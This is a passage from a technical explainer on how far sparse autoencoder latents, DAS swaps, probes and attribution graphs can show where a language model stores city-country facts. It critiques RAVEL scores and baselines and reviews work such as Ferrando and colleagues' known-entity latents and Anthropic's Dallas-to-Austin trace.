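| Apollo SAE | 54 | 52 | 67 | 35 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 56 | 47 |

And at layer 5:

| Layer 5 | Score, country as target | Score, continent as target | Country known after reconstruction | Continent known after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurons | 73 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 70 | 70 | 88 | 90 |
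| Bloom SAE | 64 | 62 | 77 | 86 |
| Both Apollo SAEs | 44 | 39–40 | 83–84 | 61–76 |

The second table combines the Apollo SAEs because the paper's own tables disagree about which is which at that layer.

At layer 1, the reconstruction from the Apollo SAE marked "+ds" leaves the model with almost no knowledge of countries (1%), yet after a swap through the same SAE the model gave the desired country 86% of the time. Chaudhary and Geiger don't explain the difference, so the 1% is best treated with some caution.

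Squared error was again a poor predictor of whether a fact survives reconstruction. At layer 5, the Apollo SAEs had two to four times the squared error of the other two, but the model gave the correct country about as often with them. Chaudhary and Geiger count this as weak evidence that end-to-end training helps preserve the model's knowledge.

### What a score of 72 is worth

The neurons and the OpenAI SAE both score a little over 70, but the separate accuracies at layer 1 suggest that this isn't partial success. In the table below, an answer counts as right if it changed when it was the target and stayed the same otherwise. The last column gives the share of coordinates (active latents for the SAE) that the mask swapped.

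| | Target | Country right | Continent right | Share swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | country | 96% | 46% | 89% |
| Neurons | continent | 97% | 48% | 12% |
| OpenAI SAE | country | 95% | 51% | 71% |
| OpenAI SAE | continent | 97% | 49% | 32% |
| DAS | country | 94% | 93% | 76% |
| DAS | continent | 99% | 94% | 21% |

Suppose the target is the country and the mask simply swaps everything, so that Lyon becomes Tokyo. The country is then always right. The continent is right only when the two cities happen to share one. If the target is the continent and the mask swaps nothing, the country is again always right, and the continent is again right only when the cities share one. If $s$ is the share of pairs on the same continent, both of these trivial strategies earn

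$$\frac{1 + s}{2}$$

Chaudhary and Geiger don't say how the 40 cities divide among continents, so $s$ has to be estimated from the results. For one target, the neuron mask swapped nearly everything and continent accuracy was 46%; for the other, it swapped very little and accuracy was 48%. At layer 5 the figures were 49% and 46%. If $s$ is about 0.47, a mask that separates nothing scores between 73 and 74.

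The neurons and the OpenAI SAE score at the trivial level. The paper's finding that the best SAE matches the neuron baseline therefore most likely means that neither separated the two attributes at all. The SAE scored 51% for the continent and the neurons 46%, but this gap is too small to mean much on a test set of 320 swaps among 40 cities. The Bloom and Apollo SAEs score below the trivial level, probably in part because their reconstructions damage the model's knowledge before any swap takes place.

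The paper plots an "empty intervention" baseline, which swaps nothing, as dotted lines in the chart of scores by layer, but doesn't give its values in the text or tables. By the arithmetic above, the continent line should be at about 73 or 74. The country line should be lower, because an empty swap gets the country right only for pairs in the same country, and fewer pairs share a country than a continent.

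DAS did much better than any trivial strategy. Even if it kept the continent for every pair of cities on the same continent, it must also have kept it for about 87% of the other pairs, since $0.47 + 0.53 \times 0.87 \approx 0.93$. So some directions do separate the two attributes, at least for these cities.

The DAS result is less impressive than a score of 94 or 96 suggests, though. At layer 1, DAS swapped 76% of its directions to change the country and 21% to change the continent. It seems to have found a fairly small set of directions for the continent and assigned nearly all the others to the country. Many of those others could encode the city's language, spelling or identity, and the test couldn't reveal this because it covered only two attributes.

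Chaudhary and Geiger also split the data by pair rather than by city, so the same 40 cities appear in training and testing. They chose this to give the SAEs the best chance, but it helps DAS at least as much, because DAS can fit these 40 cities without working on new ones. Huang and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 2 7B, where the features that multi-task DAS learned at early layers failed on unseen cities. Similarly, a linear probe at layer 7 predicted the country for 100% of known cities in unseen prompts but for only 78% of unseen cities. With new cities, the upper reference in GPT-2 small might be well below 94, especially at layer 1.

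### Where a swap can no longer change the answer

The DAS score falls after layer 7, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to information about the city leaving the city token. This movement also makes the reconstruction scores misleading in late layers. With the OpenAI SAE, knowledge of the country drops from 95% at layer 1 to 79% at layer 7, then rises to 97% at layer 10 and 100% at layer 11. The Bloom SAE's score jumps from 23% at layer 10 to 100% at layer 11, although its squared error is over 800,000 at layer 11, compared with about 550 at layer 1. GPT-2 small's layers are numbered 0 to 11, so no attention layer remains after layer 11 to move information from the city token to the answer position, and any vector substituted for the activation at that layer would score 100%.

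### How splitting, absorption and error affect a swap

Suppose we want to change Lyon's country to Japan but keep its continent. The table shows what swapping in latents from Tokyo would tend to do in an idealized case of each fault.

| Where the country signal is | What the researcher swaps | Country named | Continent named |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per country | "France" and "Japan" | Japan | Europe |
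| Split over three latents per country | One of the three | France, or a close contest | Europe |
| Split over three latents per country | All three | Japan | Europe |
| Absorbed into "Lyon" and "Tokyo" | "France" and "Japan" | France | Europe |
| Absorbed into "Lyon" and "Tokyo" | "Lyon" and "Tokyo" | Japan | Asia |
| In the error, which stays in place | Any latents | France | Europe |

*Splitting* makes the mask larger. A mask that works for every city needs at least one latent per country even without splitting, and splitting multiplies that number. If the mask misses some of the latents a country is split into, the swap leaves some of the old country's signal in place and transfers only part of the new country's. The cause score should then rise as the mask grows. The isolation score falls only if the extra latents also carry other attributes.

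A high cause score doesn't prove that the mask includes every latent that carries the concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few important latents can change a model's output even when many others share the concept. Ablation is the stricter test of completeness, because the concept stops affecting the output only when the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

*Absorption* can prevent a mask from separating two attributes. If a "Lyon" latent has taken over the directions for France and Europe, swapping it changes both country and continent, so cause is high and isolation low. Leaving it out changes neither. The OpenAI SAE's results in GPT-2 small resemble this, but the neurons show the same pattern without any SAE, and Chaudhary and Geiger didn't test for absorption. One test would be to compare cities that have their own latent with cities that don't. If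 absorption explains the results, isolation should be worse for cities with their own latent.

Leaving the error in place during a swap preserves the old answer. In the earlier example, the "Lyon" latent held 3.0 of the country signal and the error held 2.0. After a swap, the latents point to Japan while the error still points to France, and the swap doesn't copy Tokyo's own error, which may hold part of the signal for Japan. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error back in RAVEL often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02, so they leave it out. But without the error, the model has only the reconstruction to work from, and any attribute that the SAE fails to reconstruct counts against isolation. Running the swap with and without the error shows which problem is larger.

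When the "France" latent is silent, the direction of the swap also matters. With Lyon as the base city and Tokyo as the source, swapping the "France" and "Japan" latents adds Japan without removing the France signal carried elsewhere. If the Japan signal is strong enough, the model outputs "Japan" and the test appears to succeed, although the "France" latent contributed nothing. The reverse swap, with Lyon as the source and Tokyo as the base, is more informative. Both country latents are zero on Lyon, so the swap removes Japan from Tokyo without adding anything that would make the model output "France". If adding the "Lyon" latent to the mask produces "France", that latent can supply the country. It may do so by supplying Lyon's identity, which isolation or the ablation along the probe direction would help to rule out.

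### Recent scores, and what doing nothing earns

By definition, a mask that swaps nothing scores about 0 on cause and nearly 1 on isolation, so its disentanglement score is about 0.5. The score is higher if the test includes pairs that already share the target value. This baseline changes how we should interpret the first results for SAEs on RAVEL. The figures below are percentages for Llama 2 7B, averaged over all five entity types.

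| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The model answered about 95% of the underlying prompts correctly, so changing nothing would have scored about 48, as much as the SAE did. For individual attributes, the SAE again came close to the two trivial strategies. It scored 5.0% on cause and 91.8% on isolation when the target was the language of an unseen city, and 70.0% on cause and 40.4% on isolation when the target was the country.

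That SAE had only 16,384 latents, which is small by current standards, and Huang and colleagues trained it on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. They also chose its latents with a classifier rather than a mask trained on swaps, which may have lowered the score.

SAEBench uses a trained mask and a smaller task that covers country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, train the mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000. On Gemma-2-2B, multi-task DAS with a mask scored 0.87, which is used as the upper reference.

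*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of the recent SAE scores on this test, for a design called BeFOND. BeFOND starts from a guess about which latents are active and revises it over ten rounds, during which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. A latent can therefore drop out when another explains the same part of the activation better. BeFOND has no encoder, whereas an ordinary SAE's encoder computes each latent once, mostly independently of the others.

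| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Latents | Cause | Isolation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 524,000 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 524,000 | | | 0.756 |
| BatchTopK | 524,000 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| BatchTopK | 16,000 | 0.692 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| ReLU, from Ghosh and colleagues | 16,000 | | | 0.61–0.66 |

If the upper reference of 0.87 applies to this setup, the larger BatchTopK SAE covers about two thirds of the distance from 0.5 to 0.87, and BeFOND covers almost 90%. Their scores differ by much more than 0.004, the smallest reliable difference in Chanin's audit of the combined score. However, Vafaii and colleagues both developed BeFOND and ran the comparison, and BeFOND's repeated rounds take more computation.

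Simply making a dictionary larger helped less. Going from 16,000 to 524,000 latents raised the BatchTopK score by 0.019, compared with 0.041 for BeFOND. More training data doesn't reliably help either. In one setting that Ghosh and colleagues tested, a ReLU SAE scored 0.657 after 5 million tokens and 0.641 after 500 million.

A higher L0 tends to improve RAVEL scores. Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find the best scores at L0 values above 400, well outside the range researchers usually consider interpretable. They suggest that a sparser SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, as happens in absorption.

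Nearly all of these recent scores come from a single model. According to Ghosh and colleagues, SAEBench currently supports RAVEL only for Gemma models, so they couldn't run it on Qwen or Pythia. A researcher who works with another model has to build the test herself, and she can then avoid some of the problems above:

1. Use source cities that differ from the base city in country, continent and language. Swapping everything and swapping nothing then both score about 50, and any higher score reflects some separation.
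2. Keep the test cities, including Lyon, out of the training data for both the mask and DAS.
3. Run an empty mask through the same SAE. Any right answers that the model loses are due to the reconstruction and not to the swap.
4. Report cause and isolation separately, along with the number of latents in the mask.

The number of latents in the mask matters because the score does not depend on it. A mask of 300 latents can score 0.8 even when the dictionary has no usable latent for France.

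## Reading a trace across layers

Suppose a swap at layer 9 shows that a "France" latent supplies Lyon's country, and no such latent fires at layer 8. This doesn't establish that the model recalls the country at layer 9, because layer 8 usually has its own SAE, and each SAE splits, absorbs and misses different things. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the developers of Gemma Scope trained a separate SAE for every layer and sublayer, and that Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for one model.

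The invented numbers below show how the country signal at "Lyon" might change across layers. Each layer has its own probe, and the signal is measured in standard deviations of that probe's projection among cities outside France, so that layers whose activations differ in size can be compared.

| Layer | "France" latent | "Lyon" latent | Other latents | Error | Total above cities outside France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
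| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

The "France" latent fires only at layer 9. The country becomes readable at layer 7 and stays readable.

A latent can also drop out because it was barely active. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) counted how often a latent stops firing for exactly one token and then fires again. Such a gap followed 5 to 11% of a typical latent's runs of activity. A JumpReLU threshold or a top-k rule can cause these gaps. The count covers gaps between tokens, but a latent close to the cutoff could also switch on and off between layers for the same reason.

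### What one layer adds

The residual stream allows a test of arrival that needs no SAE. Layer 9 adds an attention output $a^9$ and an MLP output $m^9$ to the activation from layer 8, so for a probe direction $p_9$ fitted at layer 9,

$$p_9 \cdot x^9 - p_9 \cdot x^8 = p_9 \cdot a^9 + p_9 \cdot m^9$$

If the right side is no larger for Lyon than for cities outside France, layer 9 added little country signal along this direction. The signal was already there, and the new latent probably reflects a change of dictionary. If the right side is much larger for Lyon, the next step is to test a probe for the country trained on layer 8. If that probe succeeds, layer 9 may only have moved the fact to a new direction. If it fails and a probe trained the same way on layer 9 succeeds, there is much stronger evidence that the fact arrived at layer 9.

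Even then, the model may not retrieve the fact at layer 9. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts need several layers of processing, so the last step before the country becomes readable may depend on earlier steps that country probes don't detect.

### Matching latents between layers

To say that a latent persists or disappears, a researcher has to decide which latent at layer 9 corresponds to which at layer 8. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that makes the weights of paired latents as similar as possible. For the decoder directions, this means minimising

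$$\sum_i \left\lVert \theta_i^{(8)} d_i^{(8)} - \theta_{\pi(i)}^{(9)} d_{\pi(i)}^{(9)} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the latent's JumpReLU threshold. Activations and thresholds both grow from layer to layer, so multiplying each decoder direction by $\theta_i$ makes its length reflect the size of the latent's contribution to the output. Dividing the latent's encoder weights by $\theta_i$ offsets this change and keeps the SAE's output the same. This rescaling improved the matches.

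A language model then compared the written descriptions of matched latents in Gemma 2 2B. It rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning before layer 10, but the share of such pairs rose after that. Latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed recognisably similar to their matches for about five layers.

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the matching failures before layer 10 mainly to the SAEs, so layer 10 may not be a turning point in the model itself. L0 varies widely across the SAEs for layers 0 to 4 (102, 108, 141, 59 and 125), and choosing SAEs with similar L0 values made the matched latents better at predicting the next layer's activation. But L0 only ranges from 68 to 73 across layers 5 to 9, so it doesn't easily explain the failures there. They also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

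Three other problems matter for facts:

- **Splits.** If layer 8 has one "France" latent and layer 9 has three, a one-to-one pairing can keep only one of them. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some latents don't match in this way.
- **Missing partners.** The method gives every latent a partner, even when the other dictionary has nothing similar. A large distance between the two is the warning sign.
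- **Absorption.** In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the general latent kept its decoder direction and still stopped firing on some of its cases. Two "France" latents can therefore match perfectly while only one fires on Lyon.

The researcher should therefore also run both latents on a list of French cities and see where they disagree.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) traces a latent backwards from a later layer. It compares the latent's decoder direction with those of the SAEs for the previous layer, the attention output and the MLP output, and takes the closest match in each. If a "France" latent at layer 9 closely matches a latent in the MLP output but none in the previous layer, the MLP might have just written it, but layer 8's dictionary could also be missing the matching latent. To trace a latent across more layers, the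 method chains matches between consecutive layers. In Balagansky and colleagues' tests, chained matches became less reliable with distance.

Another option is to skip the matching and run layer 9's SAE on the activation from layer 8. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) did something similar for latents that fired on a base prompt but were missing at the noun of a phrase built from it. It applied the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing to earlier parts of the computation. For middle layers, this found roughly 60% of the missing latents, and for early and late layers it found fewer. In the Lyon example, if layer 9's "France" latent fires on layer 8's activation, the signal was probably already present at layer 8. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because that SAE never trained on activations from layer 8.

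Some methods build the link between layers into training. Sparse crosscoders learn latents that several layers share. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the latents of each layer to predict those of the next, working backwards from the model's output. This favours information that affects the output, so a country that the model retrieves at "Lyon" but doesn't use might get no latent.

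### The "known entity" latents in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that show whether a model knows anything about a name. They used nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model for several attributes of each entity. For a city, these are its country, population, elevation and coordinates. Count the entity as known if the model gets at least two right and as unknown if it gets none right, and discard the rest.
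2. At the last token of the name, record which latents fire in each layer.
3. Score each latent by the share of known entities on which it fires minus the share of unknown ones:

$$s = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

4. Take each latent's lowest score over the four types of entity, and keep the latent for which this is highest. Exclude latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens.

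They did the same in reverse for unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "San Francisco", and the "unknown" latent fires on "Michael Joordan".

The scores of the best latents rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. Latents that worked for all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers, while latents in the early layers were more specialised. Ferrando and colleagues see this as a hierarchy within the model.

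The curve compares the best latents from a different SAE at each layer, though, so it could partly reflect how well each SAE represents recognition. Ferrando and colleagues used the default SAE for each layer. If these are the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues list, L0 hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 9, so sparsity is unlikely to explain the last part of the rise. Splitting and absorption could still differ between layers. Training a separate probe at each layer to distinguish known from unknown entities would help show how much of the curve is due to the SAEs.

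The researchers tested whether the latents affect behaviour by adding their decoder directions to the chat model's activations. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them slightly, and in one example led the model to invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

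These interventions were large, about twice the length of the activation. Ferrando and colleagues compared them with random latents at the same strength, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But the latents may have less influence at the strengths they normally reach.

Attention seems to mediate part of the effect. Heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B extract attributes from the entity token, and they attend to it more when the entity is known. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention, even for known entities, and adding the "known" direction increased it.

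None of this makes the "known" latent a sign that the model has recalled a particular attribute:

- It fires on well-known cities in any country, so it doesn't distinguish Lyon from Tokyo. If it fires equally strongly on both, swapping it between them changes nothing.
- A city counts as known if the model gets its population and elevation right, even if it gets the country wrong.
- Recognition may come well before extraction. For Detmold, a town in Germany, a head in layer 20 promotes "German" and "Germany", eleven layers after the scores peak. The country may have become readable at "Detmold" somewhere in between, or the head's own weights may have supplied it.

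The "unknown" label has a similar weakness, because a model can fail to state a fact that it still stores. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) fine-tuned three models on facts new to them, and the models then answered fewer test questions correctly. Steering a single latent in the middle layer restored some of the lost answers. Of the recovered facts, 72 to 87% were also accessible to a model fine-tuned on facts it already knew. Fine-tuning had apparently blocked access to these facts without erasing them.

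### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a fact that takes two steps. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step that represents Texas and could manipulate it.

They used a *cross-layer transcoder* instead of an ordinary SAE. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts its output, again with a sparse set of latents. In the cross-layer version, as described in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the latents at each layer help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

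$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f^k$$

A concept that persists over ten layers then needs only one latent, instead of one in each of ten separate SAEs. This removes much of the matching problem. A latent's layer number now identifies only where it reads its input. For example, a "Texas" latent at layer 8 may write to many later layers.

The researchers build an *attribution graph* from the latents active on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms, and its edges show how strongly one node directly affects another. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for models with pre-trained transcoders. The method fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original run and adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so the graph reproduces the model's output on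 that prompt.

Grouping related latents is one way to deal with splitting. Several latents represented aspects of Texas, so the researchers grouped them by hand into a single node. They did the same for latents that led the model to name a capital. When they replaced the activations of the Texas group with those of a California group, the model answered "Sacramento". A researcher tracing Lyon can similarly add up the contributions of all the latents that represent its country.

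Grouping latents by hand relies on the researcher's judgement, and absorption makes that judgement harder. A "Dallas" latent that has absorbed Texas could go in either the Dallas group or the Texas group. The graph also contains a direct edge from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. That edge could reflect a real association between the two cities, or it could appear because a "Dallas" latent contains some of the Texas direction. Ablating only the Texas component of that latent, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", would help distinguish between these explanations.

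The transcoder may also favour such shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections and still reproduce the same behaviour. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. This bias would tend to hide a step through Texas, so it doesn't explain why one appeared. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because the bias could have produced it.

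According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, error nodes in attribution graphs often have substantial influence, especially for complex, rare or unusual prompts. A graph for an obscure village could therefore be much less complete than one for Dallas.

The method paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also tested the largest transcoder without these corrections and found that the transcoder's top prediction matched the model's on only 50% of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are selected successes. They use each graph to form hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the model itself.

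An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns doesn't show why a head attends to the city token, so it would hide the main effect Ferrando and colleagues found. If an "unknown entity" latent stops the heads from reading a city's country, the graph shows the resulting attention but not the latent's effect on it.

Word order also affects what a trace can show. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" and "state" come before the city, so the model can use them while it processes "Dallas". In "Lyon is a city in the country of", the word "country" comes after the city. Finding Texas in a prompt like the Dallas one therefore doesn't show that the model retrieves the state whenever it reads "Dallas".

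### Latents that fire when the fact is absent

The errors described so far mostly lead a reader to overlook a fact, but a latent can also fire when the model doesn't represent the property in its label. Dense SAEs have more latents that do this, because a high L0 tends to lower precision.

Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "known" latent fired on 6% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 13.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and 22% in Gemma 2 9B. These may not all be mistakes, since some titles may have appeared in earlier text. The "unknown" latent fired on 53%, 76% and 55%, respectively. At least 41% of the titles activated neither latent in Gemma 2 2B, so an inactive "unknown" latent doesn't show that the model knows a song.

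**Labels from top examples.** People and automatic labelling tools often name a latent after the texts on which it fires most strongly, and it may behave differently at lower strengths. Suppose a latent labelled "France" fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample:

| Activation | Tokens | About places in France | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 4 to 8 | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Below 4 | 800 | 200 | 25% |
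| All | 1,000 | 370 | 37% |

Precision estimates should use examples with activations similar to the one under study, preferably city names in the same kind of prompt. If the latent fires on "Lyon" with a strength of 2, the relevant precision is 25%, even though the label would look perfect on the top 50 examples.

Automatic scoring tests labels more systematically. In the version Chanin audited, one language model writes a label and another uses it to predict where the latent fires in new text. The average score for a Gemma Scope SAE was 0.839, and it barely changed when he repeated the test with different random seeds. He couldn't check the scores against known features, because his artificial data contained no language. A stable average is also only weak evidence that a particular "France" latent is labelled correctly.

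A "France" latent may also fire at "Lyon" because of earlier text in the prompt, such as a solved example that reads "Paris is a city in the country of France". Replacing the example with one about Japan tests this.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether good explanations of an SAE's latents show that the SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well the explanations predicted where the latents fired.

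In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores, so a latent can have a clear, accurate label even in a model that has learned nothing. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred scored close to chance.

One reason may be that the input text is already sparse: any given word or topic appears on only a few tokens. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly inactive properties and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

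$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The same sparse properties are still present, but along new directions, and an SAE may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

Several findings limit how far this result goes:

- Latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers.
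- The gap between trained and random models was clearer in small models such as Pythia-70M. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.
- In work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful concepts in chess may not be sparse in the way that words are.
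- Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. They argue that average scores can't establish that they do.

For Lyon, this matters most for very specific latents. An SAE trained on a random model could easily learn a "Lyon" latent, since the token has the same embedding each time. A latent that fires on Lyon, Marseille and Strasbourg requires their activations to have something in common. If the random model keeps the original embeddings, these may already place French cities close together. A useful baseline is therefore to keep the embeddings, randomise the other weights, train an SAE in the same way and find its best latent for French cities. If that latent does as well on unseen cities as the trained model's "France" latent, the "France" label is no evidence that later layers recalled the country.

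### From observation to claim

The claims in the last column hold only if the tests rule out the other explanations. "Readable" means readable by a probe that has passed the earlier checks on unseen cities and on spelling.

| Observation | Possible explanations | Tests that separate them | Strongest claim then justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general latent is silent on Lyon | The concept is split; another latent has absorbed it; the latent is just below its threshold; the signal is in the error; the country is absent | Probe the activation; compute the contributions of all latents and the error along the probe direction | If the probe fails here but works at another layer: "The country is not linearly readable at this token and layer." |
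| The latent appears late, at layer 9 but not at layer 8 | The dictionary or L0 changed; layer 8 held the signal in other latents or the error; layer 9 moved it to a new direction; layer 9 made it readable | Train a probe for each layer; measure what layer 9 adds along its own probe direction; run layer 9's SAE on layer 8's activation | If only the layer 9 probe succeeds and layer 9 adds the signal: "The country becomes linearly readable at this token at layer 9." |
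| The latent disappears at a later layer | A more specific latent took over; the latent fell below its threshold; the new SAE misses the signal; the signal faded at this token | Continue the probe at this token; probe later tokens; look for other latents that contribute | If the signal fades here and appears later in the prompt: "The country is no longer readable at the city token but is readable at a later one." |
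| An entity latent fires | The model recognises the name; the latent carries the city's identity; it has absorbed the country; its label is imprecise | Measure its precision; ablate it with and without its country component; swap it between cities and check other attributes | If removing the country component removes its effect: "This latent supplies country information that the model uses here." Otherwise, at most: "The model recognises this name." |
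| The model loses the fact when the reconstruction replaces the activation | The error contains the country; it contains the city's identity; the replacement disrupted the model in other ways | Add realistic control errors of the same length; remove only the error's country component; swap errors between cities | If removing that component alone causes the failure: "The SAE's error contains country information that the model needs here." |
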